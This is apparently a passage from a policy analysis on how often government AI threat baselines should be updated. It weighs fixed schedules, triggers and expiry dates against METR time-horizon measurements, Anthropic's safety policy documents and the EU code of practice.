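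Cotra's forecast shows that an expert's view of the trend can need revising within two months. On 14 January 2026, she predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be under 15. She had taken the long-run trend and added a few hours in case growth had sped up. By 5 March, after METR measured Claude Opus 4.6, she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. Officials who use the formula should therefore recalculate *D* at every update to keep the schedule from going out of date.

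### Why a doubled horizon doesn't double the risk

The effect of a longer horizon depends on how long the attacker's task is. Take a task that would need 20 hours of expert work, AISI's estimate for its 32-step simulated attack. With the curve METR fits to its results, and *b* = 1 for simplicity, the chance of success changes like this:

| 50% horizon before and after one doubling | Chance of completing a 20-hour task |
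|---|---|
| 1 hour to 2 hours | 5% to 9% |
| 20 hours to 40 hours | 50% to 67% |
| 160 hours to 320 hours | 89% to 94% |

The first doubling nearly doubles the chance of success but leaves it low, and the last barely changes it. An assessor can therefore accept a larger *k* when models are far below or far above the length that matters, but should choose a small one when they are close to it.

An attack can also depend on steps that a better model doesn't help with. If an attacker has a 50% chance of making a workable plan and a 10% chance of obtaining the materials, the overall chance is 5%. Better planning could raise that to at most 10%, however long the model's horizon became.

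The steps of an attack change more slowly than test scores, as the lasting barriers to biological weapons show. The list of steps may therefore need only a yearly review, while the evidence on how much AI helps at each step needs updating every few months.

A longer horizon can still add a step to the list or remove one. In the 2025 espionage campaign, people had to approve the main stages of each attack. If agents no longer need that approval, an attacker needs fewer skilled people, and officials have to revise the threat model even if the technical steps stay the same.

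### Schedules, triggers and expiry dates

A fixed schedule is the easiest to run because staff know when drafts are due and readers know when to expect a new edition. But models don't come out at regular intervals, so a major result may have to wait for the next edition.

With triggers, officials update the baseline when a specified event occurs, such as a developer releasing a much stronger model, a score crossing a threshold, or a serious incident. Developers already use such triggers. Nine of them, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, use capability thresholds in their safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of fine-tuning triggered full testing, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Effective compute combines the computing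 power used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it.

A trigger like this adjusts to the pace of progress. Anthropic's current policy gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes about 7.6 months. If progress were twice as fast, the same increase would take about 3.8 months, and the tests would come sooner without anyone rewriting the policy.

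However, someone has to watch for the trigger, and the measurement behind it has to work. METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 56 minutes on its old tasks and 60 minutes on the new ones. A trigger at one hour would have gone off on the new tasks but not the old ones. It is safer to set the trigger well below the level at which the claim would fail, and to require a fresh check if the test becomes too easy.

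Expiry dates are a way to time checks for single claims. Let *m* be the factor by which a measurement would have to grow before the claim failed. If growth continues at the same rate, the claim will last

time until expiry = *D* × log₂(*m*)

Suppose officials had agreed that the claim that agents "struggle to perform most tasks" would fail once the 50% horizon on software reached an hour. GPT-4's horizon in March 2023 was 3.5 minutes, so the horizon had to grow by a factor *m* of about 17, or 4.1 doublings. METR's original seven-month doubling time, which nobody had yet estimated in 2023, would have put the expiry date in August 2025. On METR's newer estimates, the claim failed in February 2025, about six months earlier, because progress was faster than the long-run trend.

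A more cautious rule, checking at half the calculated time, would have put the first check in May 2024, when the claim still held, given GPT-4o's five minutes. Repeating the calculation from there puts the second check in June 2025, still more than three months late. An expiry date therefore works best alongside a trigger. The trigger can catch a sudden jump, and the date makes sure that someone eventually checks if the trigger fails.

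The 2023 biology claim was that it "remains unclear" whether AI adds anything beyond web search. No model's score could have shown that this claim was out of date, so deciding when to update it needs a different method. The obvious trigger for an update was the first study with an internet-only comparison group.

The next table shows when each design would have led officials to revisit the two claims, if editions had started in October 2023 and each had a two-month delay.

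| Design | "Struggle to perform most tasks" | "Remains unclear" |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly editions | October 2025 | October 2024 |
| Six-monthly editions | October 2025 | April 2024 |
| Trigger | April 2025, when METR listed o3 with a horizon above an hour | January 2024, with the first controlled studies |
| Expiry date | Checks in May 2024 and June 2025 | October 2024, if officials had allowed a year |
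| Frequently updated table | April 2025, when METR listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet | January 2024, as a new row |

Six-monthly editions would have updated the agent claim no sooner than yearly ones, because METR's results appeared in March 2025, shortly after the cut-off for the April edition. The trigger dates also make updates look slightly faster than they would have been, because officials would still have needed time to rewrite and review the text.

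### A slow text with a fast table

The last design in the table splits the baseline into a slowly changing text that sets out the threat models and a separate table of measurements that is updated as results arrive. For the agent claim, the text would explain why an agent's ability to work independently for long periods matters to an attacker, and the measurements table would give the latest time horizon, the model, the test conditions and the date. For the biology claim, the text would list the steps of an attack, and each row of the measurements table would give a study's participants, the models they used, what the comparison group had, and the result with its uncertainty interval.

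METR's web page of time horizons shows that a small organisation can keep such a table current, at least for a while. METR added models on 15 dates between March 2025 and May 2026, about once a month, which is close to the shortest interval in the table of doubling times. But it then added none for months, and in November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. A table that stops changing can give the impression that capabilities have plateaued, so it should include a note when its tests have become too easy.

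Updating more often doesn't help if the evidence takes too long to come out. The results of the laboratory trial with novices were published about six months after it ended. If the relevant skills doubled every 4.7 months, the formula would give an interval of minus 1.3 months for *k* = 2. Biological skills may grow at a different rate, but a negative interval means the evidence is already too old when it is published, so no update schedule would help.

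Anthropic divides its documents in a similar way. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the company keeps its rules in the Responsible Scaling Policy and its specific safety goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, suspects that the goals are separate because they change so often, and Anthropic did replace some of them within six weeks. The Responsible Scaling Policy, which was supposed to change slowly, also had five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Most of the changes were narrow, such as a clearer definition of a threshold, so someone who relied on a particular rule would learn more from the changelog than from the version number.

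### The intervals developers and regulators use

Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of its models and the measures against them. The European Union has a voluntary code of practice that helps developers comply with its AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, applies to the most advanced models. Developers who sign it send the EU's AI Office a Model Report on each of these models.

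| Document | Regular interval | Reasons for an earlier update |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | 3 to 6 months | A significantly more capable public model, or an internal model with significantly greater risks |
| Model Reports under the EU code | 6 months for a developer's most capable models | Evidence that materially undermines the case for acceptable risk |
| Developers' safety frameworks under the EU code | Assessment every 12 months | Serious incidents, or material changes in models or safeguards |
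| The chapter of the EU code itself | 2 years, as proposed by its chairs | Emergencies, in rare cases |

Anthropic's Risk Reports have to describe the situation as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. With *L* = 1, the evidence is four months old when the next report replaces it on a three-month schedule, and seven months old on a six-month schedule. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, that allows growth of 1.8 and 2.8 times respectively, so only the three-month schedule meets *k* = 2. Early updates reduce the problem, because Anthropic has to publish an analysis within 30 days if it finds that an internal model has significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed in public.

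The EU code exempts a developer from the six-month update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. The exemption for unchanged models makes sense for a document about one model but wouldn't work for a baseline. An unchanged model may add much less to an attacker's options once stronger ones are on sale, and it may become more dangerous when someone builds better tools for it. The code covers better tools separately, by making access to additional tools a reason for an early update.

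The code's "similarly safe" exception deliberately allows an old baseline. A developer can compare a new model with an older one it knows well, even one released before the code was published, if it has no reasonable grounds to believe the older model's risks are unacceptable. The new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the older model's, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a company that has shown its largest model to be safe and so has little extra to do for two smaller models with similar safeguards. An old baseline does little harm here because a stronger model fails the comparison and needs a full assessment.

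The code also requires developers to list the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a model's risks would no longer hold, and to update the report if one of those conditions is met. Governments could do the same for the main judgments in a baseline. For the 2023 agent claim, the expiry condition could have been an agent finishing half of a set of hour-long tasks.

These company reports don't automatically keep a public baseline current. Developers give the full Model Reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office could use what it learns to correct a shared threat model without revealing a company's secrets, but the code doesn't require this.

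A company can also be slow to conclude that it has crossed its own threshold. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic judged in its August 2026 risk report that its models had not yet sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR published its estimate of a near doubling on 5 November. Cotra, who works at METR, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

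The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't settle whether the threshold was crossed, and Anthropic's definition also requires a plausible link to automated research. But one of Anthropic's own documents had given an estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier, and another had given about 1.7. METR's figure was higher partly because it included unreleased models. Three months between reports is a long time when an estimate is this close to a threshold, even for a company with all the data.

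### Stability, staff and access

Updating too often can make the assessments worse. Anthropic used to repeat its evaluations every three months. It once finished three days late and judged that the extra time had produced better results. In October 2024, it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities. A rushed test can understate the risk just as an old baseline can, and the error is harder to spot because the test is recent.

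Developers also need time to plan. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU chapter proposed reviews every two years, partly so that companies would know what to expect. A two-year interval is reasonable for rules on how to assess a model, but far too slow for statements about what models can do. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 34-fold in two years.

Changing the tests can also make it look as though models have progressed. When METR introduced its new tasks, its horizon estimate fell by 57% for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. GPT-5's estimated horizon went from about 16 times GPT-4's to about 59 times, though neither model had changed. METR limited the confusion by retesting 14 older models and publishing both sets of results. Officials who replace a test in a baseline should do the same, or run the old test alongside the new one for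 a few releases.

The formula doesn't account for whether enough people are available to do the work. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure one model's time horizon, and it skips some releases. At one model a month and two weeks each, a team would spend about 24 weeks a year on a single row of the table. The EU code describes 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, which is about as long as the whole interval between updates if the doubling time is 89 days. Repeating every test for every update is therefore unrealistic. Testers could run a few quick measurements on each major model, and start the slow ones only if the quick results have changed enough that a claim might no longer hold.

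In 2025, the EU chapter's chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also warned that nobody there had the job of following frontier AI developments, because the staff constantly had urgent deadlines. Such an office would struggle to notice when a trigger had occurred. Assigning a few people to watch for triggers would probably help more than promising more frequent editions.

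A baseline is also limited by which models the government can examine. According to Rodriguez, METR's investigation covered three internal Anthropic models that were better than any public one. Even a government with access to such models may not be able to publish the reasons for its judgment. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful from the public version of its report, on the grounds that it could help competitors. A baseline that covers only public models can still help a developer judge what its release adds to existing tools, but it will understate what the leading companies can do internally.
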